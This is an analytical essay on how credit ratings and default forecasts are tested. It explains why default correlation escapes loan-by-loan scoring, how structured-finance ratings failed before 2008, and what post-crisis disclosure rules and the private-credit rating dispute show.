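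An outsider with the model's results and the published limits could have found the adjustments and the looser AAA limit on the day the agency issued a rating, without any scoring. Griffin and Tang found them years later, using data that the agency had supplied to its professional clients all along.

Market prices could also have given an earlier warning than defaults. The ABX indices, which tracked the cost of insuring subprime securities against default, fell sharply in early 2007, months before the mass downgrades. Critics said the market was too thin to trust and possibly open to manipulation. The indices had existed only since January 2006, so there had been little time to learn how reliable they were.

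The assumed default rates for the tranches would have been much harder to correct by scoring. Suppose one forecaster had used S&P's figure of 0.488% for BBB securities and another 2.2%, the estimate based on one collapse every 75 years. In a three-year period with no defaults, their Brier scores would be about 0.00002 and 0.0005, so the forecaster with the more realistic figure would have scored worse in 24 periods out of 25.

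## Why a record of single defaults could not reveal joint defaults

An agency could have assumed the right default rate for every security in a pool and still have badly misjudged a CDO built from it. Coval, Jurek and Stafford give a simple example in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2008). Two bonds each have a 10% chance of default. An arranger divides them into a junior tranche, which pays nothing if either bond defaults, and a senior tranche, which fails only if both do. The senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing if the defaults are independent and a 10% chance if the bonds always default together. A long record that counted similar bonds one at a time would show a 10% default rate in both cases.

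### A model with one shared cause

The standard calculation for a large pool comes from *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002). It uses the simplest model in the Gaussian copula family that the agencies used for CDOs. In this model, the pool contains a very large number of equal loans with the same probability of default, p, and the asset values of any two borrowers have the same correlation, ρ.

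The first step is to split each borrower's fortunes into a shared part and a separate part. After rescaling, the asset value of borrower i at the end of the year is:

Xᵢ = √ρ · Y + √(1−ρ) · Zᵢ

Y is the shared factor, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Y and all the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots ensure that every Xᵢ also follows this bell curve and that any two have a correlation of ρ.

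A borrower defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve is below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a draw falls below with probability p. If the threshold is Φ⁻¹(p), each borrower defaults with probability p, whatever the correlation. For p = 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

Now suppose that Y is known. Only the borrowers' separate luck remains uncertain, so defaults are independent, and each borrower's chance of default is:

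p(Y) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Y) / √(1−ρ))

In a very large pool, each loan's separate luck averages out, and the share of loans that default is p(Y). With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, 2.5% of loans default in a middling year (Y = 0) and 26% in a very bad one (Y = −2). With ρ = 0.05, only 11% default in the same bad year.

The default share exceeds some level x whenever Y is low enough. Solving p(Y) > x for Y, and taking the probability that Y falls below the result, gives:

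P(default share above x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

For a senior tranche that loses money if more than 20% of the loans default in a year, x = 20% and Φ⁻¹(x) = −0.842. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.949 × 0.842) / 0.316 = −2.68, so the tranche's chance of losing money that year is Φ(−2.68), or about 0.4%. The table gives the results for two other correlations.

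| | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the senior tranche loses money in a year | 0.01% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Expected default share | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected Brier score per loan | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Median default share | 4.6% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Chance of ten independent years without a loss to the senior tranche | 99.9% | 96% | 64% |

The risk to the senior tranche rises almost 400-fold from the first column to the last, while the expected default share stays the same. The tranche should take a loss once in nearly 9,000 years at the lowest correlation and about once in 23 years at the highest.

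In smaller pools, the loans' separate luck does not fully average out. Vasicek's correction for n equal loans replaces ρ with ρ + (1−ρ)/n. For 100 loans, this raises the senior tranche's risk from 0.01% to about 0.03% at ρ = 0.05 and makes little difference at ρ = 0.3.

Y follows a bell curve, but losses on the pool do not. Vasicek considers a lender whose borrowers each have a 1% chance of default, with ρ = 0.4. To keep its chance of failure at 0.1%, the lender needs enough capital to cover 11 times the standard deviation of its losses. If losses followed a bell curve, 3.1 times would be enough.

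The assumption that all loans are alike matters less than one might expect. Vasicek's formula fitted the worst losses reasonably well in a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, which differed in size and risk and were affected by fourteen shared factors. Because the losses were simulated, the comparison is weak evidence about real ones.

### Scores on single loans

The expected Brier score is the same at every correlation because of a basic property of averages. Suppose a forecaster gives loan i a default probability of fᵢ, the true probability is pᵢ, and Dᵢ is 1 if the loan defaults and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the items being added depend on each other. The expected total score is therefore:

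E[Σ(fᵢ − Dᵢ)²] = Σ E[(fᵢ − Dᵢ)²] = Σ[(fᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The right-hand side depends on each loan's own forecast and default probability, but not on the default correlation ρ. If every loan has a 5% chance of default and every forecast is 5%, the expected score per loan is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for any value of ρ. The same argument applies to the logarithmic score and any other rule that scores each loan separately and adds the results.

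An analyst who believes that ρ is 0.05 and another who believes that it is 0.3 would both forecast a 5% chance of default for every loan. Their scores would therefore be identical every year, including the year in which the senior tranche failed. More years of scoring would not show which analyst was right about ρ, because neither was asked to forecast how likely the loans were to default together.

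The correlation does change how much the scores vary from year to year. If the forecast is 5% for every loan in a large pool, the average Brier score is 0.0025 + 0.9 × the default share. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) gives the median default share as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√(1−ρ)). At ρ = 0.3 this is 2.5%, which produces a score of about 0.025, roughly half the expected 0.0475. A year in which a quarter of the loans default produces a score of about 0.23. When correlation is high, scores are therefore lower (better) than expected in ordinary years, and a few very bad years raise the average to the expected value.

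Correlation can also favour a forecaster who is wrong. Suppose every loan has a 5% probability of default, and a rival forecasts 2.5%. The rival gets a better Brier score than a forecaster who says 5% whenever fewer than 3.75% of the loans default. That happens in 34% of years at ρ = 0.05 but in 61% of years at ρ = 0.3. The forecaster who says 5% still scores better on average over a long enough period.

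Watching the senior tranche would not have helped much either. It is almost certain to go ten years without a loss at ρ = 0.05 and has a 64% chance of doing so at ρ = 0.3, so a decade without losses favours the lower correlation by a factor of only about 1.5.

### What the differences between years can show

The variation in default rates from year to year does give some information about correlation. In the example, half of all years have a default share between 3.3% and 6.3% if ρ is 0.05, and between 0.8% and 6.4% if ρ is 0.3. An analyst with ten or twenty yearly figures could probably tell these two cases apart. The agencies had such figures for companies. For S&P's speculative-grade companies, the average yearly default rate of 3.54% and the standard deviation of 2.52 percentage points imply a ρ of roughly 0.09, if one treats them as a single grade.

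Short records give poor estimates of default correlation. Gordy and Heitfield (2010), in *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, found that the most common estimation methods were heavily biased at realistic sample sizes unless the analyst restricted how the parameters could differ between grades. Bad years also tend to follow bad years. *Moment estimators for autocorrelated time series and their application to default correlations* reports that methods which treat years as independent produce correlations that are too low, which makes senior tranches look safer than they are. The paper proposes a correction that removes much of the error.

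A more serious difficulty is that differences between years reveal only the shared causes that were at work during the record. Suppose that in ordinary years each loan has a 4.5% chance of default and ρ is 0.05, but that each year also has a 2% chance of a national fall in house prices, in which 30% of the loans default. There is a 60% chance that 25 years pass without such a fall. An analyst who then estimated p and ρ perfectly from those 25 years would put the senior tranche's yearly risk below 0.01%, when it is about 2%.

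Losses on the mortgage pools behind US mortgage securities had an average correlation of 0.06 in 1995–2002. This was a fair measurement of that period, but the period did not include a national fall in house prices, the most important shared cause of losses. A longer record without such a fall would have made the estimate more precise but no more relevant to how losses would be correlated during one.

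### Small errors in tranches, and in CDOs of tranches

The agencies still had to put numbers into their models, and Coval and colleagues tested how much a modest error in those numbers would matter. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default within five years and would repay half its value if it defaulted. In every pool, a junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6%, a mezzanine tranche absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, and a senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a second CDO and divided it into tranches at the same points.

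Each tranche was rated by comparing its simulated default rate with the rates that Fitch associated with each letter grade. The table shows how the ratings changed when one assumption was altered and the others were held fixed.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first CDO | AAA | A+ | BBB- | AAA | A+ |
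| Mezzanine, first CDO | BBB- | BB- | B+ | B+ | CCC |
| Mezzanine, second CDO | AAA | B+ | C | BBB- | Below the scale |
| Senior, second CDO | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

The original correlation of 0.20 seems to be √ρ, the weight on the shared factor in the formula above, rather than ρ itself. The published default rates fit the formula only on that reading. Correlations of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 would then correspond to ρ values of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36.

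An error in the default probability that would hardly matter to the owner of one bond can cause large losses for the owner of a tranche. Raising the probability from 5% to 7.5% would lower the bonds' rating by two notches, from BB+ to BB-, but would lower the rating of the second CDO's mezzanine tranche by nine, from AAA to BBB-. At 10%, the tranche's expected payment would fall by half.

Thin tranches cause much of this sensitivity. A mezzanine tranche that starts to lose money once pool losses reach 6% is safe while they stay around 2.5%, the average under the original assumptions, but a small shift in the distribution of losses can multiply its chance of default. Any error in estimating that chance carries into the second CDO, whose own thin tranches magnify it again.

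In the simulation, an error about correlation can also cause an error in the default rate. Assuming too low a correlation between loans in a pool leaves the average loan's estimated default rate unchanged, but makes the mezzanine tranche's too low. An analyst rating the second CDO would then start from a wrong individual forecast. Some of the gap between the default rates S&P assumed for mortgage securities and the realised rates could therefore have come from a mistake about how mortgages default together.

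If anything, these results understate the danger to real mortgage CDOs. Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in different pools were independent, but a fall in house prices would hit all 40 pools at once. The senior tranche of the second CDO keeps its AAA rating in every column because of that assumption. Even with independent pools, it drops to B- if the bonds' default probability is 12.5%.

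They propose treating the default rates and correlations as uncertain and averaging over the plausible values instead of choosing one. In the earlier example, an analyst who thought ρ was equally likely to be 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 would put the senior tranche's yearly risk at 1.6%, because the highest value dominates the average. This is a sensible approach, and Coval and colleagues accept its commercial consequence, that agencies could award far fewer AAA ratings. However, it still depends on the analyst including the high value.

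### An error about companies

S&P and Moody's made a related mistake about large companies, where their records were longest, so the short history of subprime mortgages does not explain the whole problem. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) examines the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which banks sold mostly between autumn 2006 and spring 2007. A CPDO used credit default swaps to sell insurance against defaults by investment-grade companies, typically insuring up to 15 times the money its investors had put in. When the market price of this insurance rose, the CPDO's existing contracts lost value, and it sold more insurance to try to recover the loss. Investors could lose about 90% of their money even if no company defaulted.

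The rating therefore depended on how far insurance prices, known as spreads, could rise. On 20 March 2007, the average spread on the usual set of companies was 0.316% of the insured sum per year. Under S&P's model, the chance that it would exceed 0.70% within six months was well below 1 in 100,000, but the spread reached 0.732% on 30 July. When Gordy and Willemann ran the model 10 million times, the spread never went above 1.02% within a year. The actual spread had reached 1.445% by the following February.

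Moody's modelled a separate spread for each rating grade. In 20 million simulations, the spreads for Aa, A and Baa companies never all reached their 20 November 2007 levels at the same time. Yet similar market conditions had occurred only five years earlier.

| Grade | Spread in October 2002 | Spread in November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Aa | 0.49% | 0.63% |
| A | 0.99% | 0.54% |
| Baa | 2.36% | 0.75% |

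Part of the problem was that Moody's assumed a correlation of only 0.08 between movements in A and Baa spreads, whereas Gordy and Willemann measured 0.39 for 2001–2003 and 0.66 for 2004 to mid-2007. But even when they raised every correlation in the model to 0.6, none of the 20 million simulations reached the November 2007 levels. The models also drew daily changes from a bell curve, which made large changes much rarer than they had been even in the calm years before the crisis. An analyst who corrected only the correlation could still have put almost no probability on a repeat of 2002.

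Gordy and Willemann acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight. They leave open whether a model from 2006 should have allowed for the crisis of 2008, although they argue that a AAA rating is by its nature a claim about extreme conditions. Their comparison with 2002 does not depend on the answer, and neither do the warnings they cite from other agencies, which had not rated the first CPDOs. In April 2007, DBRS said that reasonable assumptions could justify BBB as well as AAA, and Fitch said that the first CPDOs did not deserve even AA. The Financial Times later reported a coding error in Moody's model, but Gordy and Willemann tried several versions of the model and found that the error could not explain the result.

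One CPDO insured only financial companies. Moody's rated it Aaa in March 2007, which implied a less than 1 in 250,000 chance of default within a year, and it failed in November. Four of the companies it insured are publicly known. None of the four had been downgraded by then, and all were still rated A or better. A score based on whether those companies defaulted would have counted all four as successes.

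### Testing forecasts when defaults are correlated

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem since the early 2000s. Basel II, an international standard for bank capital, let banks estimate their own borrowers' default probabilities, so supervisors needed a way to check the estimates. In 2003 guidance quoted in *Validation of Default Probabilities*, US regulators wrote that there was "no generally agreed-upon statistical test" of systems for making such estimates. A Basel Committee working paper, *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, said it was desirable for tests to model the dependence between defaults.

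The obvious test assumes that defaults are independent and checks whether there were too many to be bad luck. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* shows how that assumption can mislead. A bank forecasts a 1% default rate for 1,000 borrowers, and 19 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of 19 or more is 0.7%, and a supervisor would reject the forecast. If they are correlated, with ρ = 0.05, the chance is 11.1%, and the supervisor would not reject it.

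*A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (Tasche, 2003) uses the one-factor model to build this allowance into a simple procedure. The light is green if the number of defaults is unremarkable. It turns yellow at a number that defaults would reach only about 5% of the time if the forecast were correct, and red at a number they would reach only about 0.1% of the time. These are the approximate limits for 1,000 borrowers and a forecast of 1%.

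| Assumed correlation | Defaults needed for yellow | Defaults needed for red |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 | 21 |
| ρ = 0.05 | 24 | 50 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 39 | 148 |

At ρ = 0.2, nearly 15% of the borrowers have to default before the supervisor can firmly reject a forecast of 1%. The test keeps honest forecasters from being blamed for a recession, but it also often misses careless ones. If the true default probability were 2%, twice the forecast, the one-factor model implies that the light would turn yellow or red in about 90% of years with independent defaults, about 30% with ρ = 0.05, and about 15% with ρ = 0.2.

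The procedure also needs a value for the correlation, ρ. Tasche calls the choice "not so obvious", suggests leaving it to national supervisors, and thinks 0.05 is appropriate for Germany. A bank has an incentive to argue for a high value when a supervisor tests its forecasts and a low value when calculating how much capital it needs. Using the same ρ for both purposes would reduce that incentive, but the test would still assume the correlation and check only the default rate.

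Another method avoids choosing ρ by treating each year's default rate as one observation, which leaves very few observations. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* reports simulations in which a bank forecasts a 2% default rate and supervisors have five years of data. If the true rate is 2.5%, a test at the 1% level rejects the forecast only 19.6% of the time. The test does detect large errors, rejecting the forecast 99.2% of the time when the true rate is 5%.

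The choice of test still matters a great deal. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) examined European banks' default forecasts for small and medium-sized companies, using data collected from 2017 to 2024. Under the independence test, 16.7% of the lending was in grades where the forecast default rate appeared too low. When the test allowed for correlation between borrowers and between years, the share was about 3%. The independence test certainly flagged some sound forecasts that met with bad luck, but the adjusted test probably missed some poor ones, because allowing for more bad luck makes poor forecasts harder to detect.

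Some portfolios have no recorded defaults. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed a cautious estimate for them, which is the highest default probability that the record does not rule out. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes the method as widely used. If 800 borrowers each have an independent probability p of defaulting within a year, the probability that none defaults is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.37%, so a year without defaults gives an upper limit of 0.37% at 95% confidence.

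Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C. They assume that the ranking is correct, so A cannot be riskier than B, or B riskier than C. They can then calculate the upper limit on A's yearly default probability from all 800 borrowers, B's from the 700 in B and C, and C's from only its own 300. The table gives these limits at 95% confidence when nobody has defaulted.

| Grade | One year, independent | One year, ρ = 0.12 | Five years, ρ = 0.12 |
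|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

When defaults are correlated, one year without defaults is much weaker evidence, because all 800 borrowers may have survived thanks to the same favourable economy. Four more years lower the limit for grade A by a factor of about eight, because the shared economic factor partly changes from year to year. The five-year figures assume that this factor has a year-to-year correlation of 0.3. If good conditions tended to last longer, the extra years would lower the limit by less.

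The method stops a bank from treating a clean record as proof of zero risk, but it does little to catch forecasts that are too low. Pluto and Tasche doubt that it would add much to such checks, because a bank's ordinary forecasts would normally be well below the limits. For example, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% for grade A would both be within the one-year limit of 1.31%.

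## What regulators changed, and the record since 2009

### A common format for default statistics

In 2007, the SEC let each rating agency decide how to calculate its published default rates. In February 2009, it required figures for one, three and ten years in every class of ratings, but agencies could still choose the method. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis, required the SEC to make the figures comparable between agencies, clear to inexperienced investors and free to read online. The SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) set out the detailed rules for the new tables, which became compulsory in January 2015.

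Differences in averaging had made it harder to compare agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2010 that some rating agencies reported only their latest cohort while others averaged many. Suppose two agencies have identical records, with three-year default rates of 2%, 2%, 2%, 12% and 2% for five successive cohorts. The one that reports only its latest cohort publishes 2%, and the one that averages all five publishes 4%.

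The SEC chose the latest cohort, mainly because ordinary investors would find it easier to understand, although it accepted that an average may better show how ratings perform in different economic conditions. DBRS, a smaller agency, objected that single-cohort results are volatile, especially for agencies with few ratings. S&P supported the choice but thought a measure such as the Gini ratio would be better for agencies that do not tie their grades to target default rates. The SEC was right to insist on default rates, since the Gini ratio cannot show that every grade has become riskier.

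The 2014 rules also standardized most of the calculation. Every rating outstanding on the start date stays in the total and receives exactly one outcome: the same grade, a different grade, default, paid off or withdrawn. An agency could once have reported any of five default rates for the invented cohort of 200 B-rated companies. The rules exclude the two that removed withdrawn ratings from the total. A missed payment counts as a default even if the agency's own definition is narrower, but a distressed exchange counts only if that definition includes it, so agencies' default counts can still differ.

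Agencies now report separate statistics for seven kinds of structured security, including mortgage securities, CDOs and securities backed by consumer debts such as car loans. DBRS warned that many of these tables would contain too few ratings to be meaningful. The SEC replied that the different kinds carry different risks, and that readers would see how many ratings each percentage was based on. Separate reporting is a clear improvement, because an average across all structured securities could hide one type's poor results among the good results of others.

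Alongside the tables, agencies publish rating histories, which list each initial rating and every later change with its date. Investors can use them to see which agency downgraded a borrower first, and researchers can use them to calculate default rates themselves. In the European Union, agencies send their data to a central repository run by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, which publishes default and transition rates calculated in the same way for all of them.

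US law still forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, but the Dodd-Frank Act lets it suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate that class with integrity. In deciding, the SEC must consider whether the agency's ratings in that class have been inaccurate over a sustained period. A poor record can therefore contribute to suspension or revocation, but the Act sets no default rate that triggers either.

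### Reading one row

Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* is a recent Exhibit 1 in the standard format. The row below, from its one-year table for companies, combines the original's separate columns for each notch into higher and lower grades.

| Rating on 31 December 2023 | Companies | Higher grade a year later | Still AA | Lower grade | Default | Paid off | Withdrawn |
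|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 71 | 3% | 97% | none | none | none | none |

The agency upgraded two of the 71 companies and left the other 69 at AA. None defaulted. Even if defaults were independent, a year without any among 71 companies would be consistent with a yearly default rate of up to 4.1% at 95% confidence, which is higher than S&P's long-run average of 2.93% for B companies. The ten-year table covers a longer period, but it starts with only 28 AA companies.

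Withdrawn ratings can make a row harder to interpret. Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) covers 1,138 companies that the agency rated at the end of 2014. By the end of 2024, the agency had withdrawn about a third of those ratings, including 33 of the 60 at B+. The table does not show what happened to companies after their ratings were withdrawn, and a few unrecorded defaults among the 33 would noticeably change the default rate for such a small group.

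### What the tables leave out

The compulsory tables no longer cover the financial crisis. The ten-year table for 2024 starts at the end of 2014, and the tables for 2019 were the first to exclude all the defaults of 2008–2009. Agencies may link to longer averages, and S&P publishes them, but the figures that every agency must calculate in the same way now cover a decade without a national collapse in US house prices.

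The tables do not show default correlation either. Suppose two agencies each rate 1,000 tranches BBB, and 20 of each agency's tranches default within ten years. The first agency's 20 belong to unrelated pools and default at different times over the decade, while the second agency's 20 all default in the same month because one lender falsified its loan records. Both agencies report a default rate of 2%, although a CDO built from the second agency's tranches would be much riskier. An analyst could find the cluster in the rating histories, but those would not show what correlation the agency assumed.

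The way agencies count structured securities makes this harder to see. They count a company once, however many bonds it has issued, but count each rated tranche of a structured deal separately. If the failure of one pool of loans causes six tranches to default, the table records six defaults, just as it would if six tranches from unrelated pools had defaulted.

The tables also omit loss severity, so a tranche that pays interest late but eventually repays in full counts the same as one that loses everything. The tables report only what happened, so they cannot show how a security would fare in a recession or housing collapse that has not occurred. Agencies cannot add such results to Exhibit 1, because the SEC limits extra material to short explanations of the method and links to other statistics.

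Some of the missing information appears in a form that the Dodd-Frank Act requires agencies to publish with each rating. The form must describe the main assumptions, including default correlation for structured products, and give the expected probability of default and the expected loss. It must also identify the five assumptions that would affect the rating most if they were wrong. These requirements address the errors behind the failed mortgage CDOs much more directly than a default table does. But each form covers only one rating, and Exhibit 1 does not compare the forms' assumptions with later results.

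### One letter, different risks

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, agencies must also have procedures for assessing the probability that an issuer will default, defining every rating symbol, and using each symbol consistently across all types of debt. An agency can still use separate sets of symbols for different types of debt. The first requirement is in some tension with the agencies' position that a rating does not stand for a probability, although they do not have to publish the probabilities they assess.

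*Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) provides the best test of consistency. It uses Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010, with full data for most types of debt and a sample for US municipal bonds. The Review of Finance, which published it, summarises the results as follows.

| Type of debt | Share of A-rated debt that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated debt |
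|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal | 0.00% | 0.44 | −48.11 points |
| National governments | 0.00% | 0.36 | −17.71 points |
| Companies | 0.51% | 0.40 | 12.39 points |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 | −2.25 points |
| Structured securities | 26.97% | 0.16 | 36.39 points |

An A-rated structured security was about 53 times as likely to default as A-rated company debt. The accuracy ratio, a measure of ranking closely related to the Gini ratio, was also lowest for structured securities, so Moody's had ranked them poorly as well as underestimating their overall risk. The ratio's values here are not directly comparable with S&P's. Upgrades of A-rated municipal bonds far outnumbered downgrades, which suggests that Moody's had been too strict with municipal debt.

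Issuers sold most structured securities shortly before the worst housing collapse since the 1930s, so a sample ending in 2010 may contain too many bad years for structured debt and overstate its long-run default risk. Cornaggia and colleagues tested for this by adjusting their analysis of rating changes for date of issue, size, interest rate and maturity. The differences between types of debt remained. They were largest in 2007–2010 but also appeared in other periods. Timing is therefore unlikely to explain all of the differences, though the data cover only one such collapse.

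The study attributes much of the difference to fees. In 2005, structured securities earned the agencies 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds, and the most generous ratings went to the types of debt that brought in the most revenue. The study also considers two other explanations, rating shopping and pressure from investors who must hold highly rated debt. Rating shopping should inflate ratings most for debt that is hard to analyse, because agencies disagree about it more, but municipal and government debt is also hard to analyse and its ratings were the least generous. Investor pressure should have inflated ratings for every type of debt in every period, which did not happen.

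The fee explanation is persuasive about the direction of the errors, but fees need not account for their full size. The study also points to differences in the underlying risks, and even an agency with no interest in the fee could have misjudged how strongly structured securities tend to fail together.

S&P's longer record shows a similar gap. The five-year default rate for AAA ratings was 0.34% for companies (1981–2024) and 3.49% for structured securities (1976–2024). The structured figure counts only one originally AAA security from each deal, so a large deal with many AAA tranches does not dominate it. S&P Global Ratings also gives structured default rates for every grade, with data up to 2022, which can be compared with the company averages for 1981–2024.

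| Grade | Companies, within 5 years | Structured securities, within 5 years | Structured rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.34% | 3.53% | 10 |
| AA | 0.28% | 7.84% | 28 |
| A | 0.39% | 10.86% | 28 |
| BBB | 1.36% | 17.68% | 13 |
| BB | 5.75% | 22.38% | 3.9 |
| B | 15.60% | 32.02% | 2.1 |
| CCC (CCC/C for companies) | 46.53% | 45.78% | 1.0 |

The gap is widest at AA and A and disappears at CCC. Structured securities rated BBB defaulted slightly more often than companies rated B, two grades lower. S&P says its structured ratings have ranked securities correctly, and the table supports this, since the default rate rises with every step down the scale. But the same letter has meant very different levels of risk for structured securities and for companies.

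The long-run average default rate for AAA structured securities combines two very different periods. In the five years to the end of 2022, their default rate was only 0.06%. The long-run average fell from 3.53% to 3.49% between the records for 2022 and 2024, and it will keep falling as new securities enter the data, even if S&P doesn't change how it rates them.

Cornaggia and colleagues conclude that rules requiring ratings to perform alike across all types of debt will be hard to enforce, and they would prefer regulation that treats the types separately. That seems right, because a regulator would need decades of results to show that an agency had applied a rating symbol inconsistently, but it could immediately adjust its own capital rules to account for the difference.

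### Structured ratings after the crisis

Structured securities issued since the crisis have performed much better so far. S&P had 34,066 structured ratings outstanding at the start of 2022, and 159 of the rated securities defaulted that year. The table below groups them by date of issue, using S&P's yearly counts.

| Date of issue | Ratings at the start of 2022 | Defaults in 2022 | Default rate |
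|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | 11,381 | 147 | 1.3% |
| 2009–2021 | 22,685 | 12 | 0.05% |

More than 90% of the 159 defaults were of securities issued before 2009, so the crisis was still causing defaults more than a decade later. S&P had already rated 148 of the 159 securities CCC or CC at the start of the year, and no investment-grade structured security defaulted.

KBRA, which has published ratings only since the crisis, also looks cautious. In one-year comparisons covering 2011–2025, it upgraded 8.1% of its ratings and downgraded 2.3%. Cornaggia and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in Moody's structured ratings before 2011. An excess of upgrades is weaker evidence of strict ratings than it appears, because a senior tranche's rating can rise even if the original grade was accurate. As borrowers repay the loans in a pool, the layers below the senior tranche often cover a growing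 share of what is left.

Investors have still lost money on AAA-rated securities. In 2024, holders of the AAA tranche of a security backed by the mortgage on one Manhattan office building, 1740 Broadway, lost about a quarter of their money. The agencies had misjudged how far the building's value could fall. Diversification was not a factor, because a single building backed the debt.

The recent record does not prove that structured ratings are now sound. In September 2007 S&P could also cite very low default rates, but they came from a period without a national fall in house prices. The recession of 2020 was a better test than anything before 2007, but it was short and governments gave borrowers exceptional support. Stricter ratings probably explain part of the improvement, as do safer loans and the disappearance of most mortgage CDOs. Default rates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

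### The dispute over private ratings

The main argument about ratings in 2025 and 2026 has been over private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. US insurers hold many of these loans. Insurance regulators require more capital against riskier assets and use ratings to measure the risk, so a higher rating on a loan can save an insurer money.

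Agencies often rate such loans privately. According to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), contracts restrict who may see a private rating. Outsiders therefore cannot easily compare an agency's view of a loan with anyone else's, as published rating histories were meant to let them do. The investor who benefits from a high rating may also have some say in which agency provides it. This conflict of interest is much like the one in mortgage securities, but it gets less public scrutiny.

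Critics say the results are already visible. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports on a study that found that ratings behind a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understate risk. ESMA has also taken evidence on the subject. One response that ESMA (2026) published attaches several Financial Times articles, including one from October 2025 whose headline cites a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, that private loan ratings may be inflated.

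Egan-Jones has drawn much of the attention. Stenlund (2026), in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, reports that the agency issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is roughly 128 per analyst, or one every two working days, which leaves little time to study companies that publish few accounts. The work was not necessarily careless, since some of these may have been renewals or several ratings of one borrower. The founder, Sean Egan, defends the business and compares it to Tesla.

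On 12 August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones for ratings of asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to be able to address any concerns, and that its existing registrations for companies, banks and insurers were unaffected. It also pointed to its early warnings about Enron and Lehman Brothers. Those warnings are to its credit, but a few well-known successes are weak evidence about the accuracy of thousands of private ratings. A default rate for each grade would be much better evidence.

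KBRA has defended its own private ratings more systematically. It says it uses the same methods and staff for private and public ratings, and that its private structured ratings have been more stable, scoring 97.7% on its stability measure against 96% for public ones. Using the same methods is a real safeguard, but stability is poor evidence of accuracy, because an agency that never revised a rating would look perfectly stable until its borrowers defaulted.

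Meanwhile, defaults have risen. GlobeSt's *Private credit defaults surge to new high, Fitch reports* (2026) gives yearly default rates for the US companies that Fitch monitors privately.

| Year | Default rate |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 8.1% |
| 2025 | 9.2% |

The increase in 2025 came even though S&P's worldwide count of company defaults fell by 19% that year. Small companies accounted for many of the defaults. Among those with yearly operating earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of up to $25 million, 15.8% defaulted, compared with fewer than 4% of those earning more than $100 million. These figures alone do not show that the ratings were too high. A fair test would need the default rate for each grade, because a rate of 9.2% would be alarming for BBB companies but unremarkable for a mixture of B and CCC ones.

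### Whether publication changed the agencies

There is no good evidence that publishing default statistics made agencies rate more accurately. Structured securities issued since 2009 have a better record, which is consistent with such an effect, but the improvement began years before the standard tables of 2015. Lenders, investors and regulators all changed their behaviour after the crisis, and any of those changes could have reduced defaults.

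Inspections provide some direct evidence of agencies' conduct, which is mixed at best. An SEC report described in Carrier Management (2013) found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that all the large agencies and six smaller ones had kept inadequate records of rating decisions. Registered agencies had by then been publishing performance statistics for about six years, which was clearly not enough to make them follow their own procedures, although they might have done worse without it.

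The SEC's yearly staff reports do not settle the question, because an agency could satisfy the SEC's examiners on every point and still assume default rates that were much too low. The law requires the reports to summarize what examiners found, how the agencies responded to serious deficiencies, and whether they acted on earlier recommendations (SEC, 2025). The latest edition in the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, the report for 2025, came out in April 2026, after the edition cited here.

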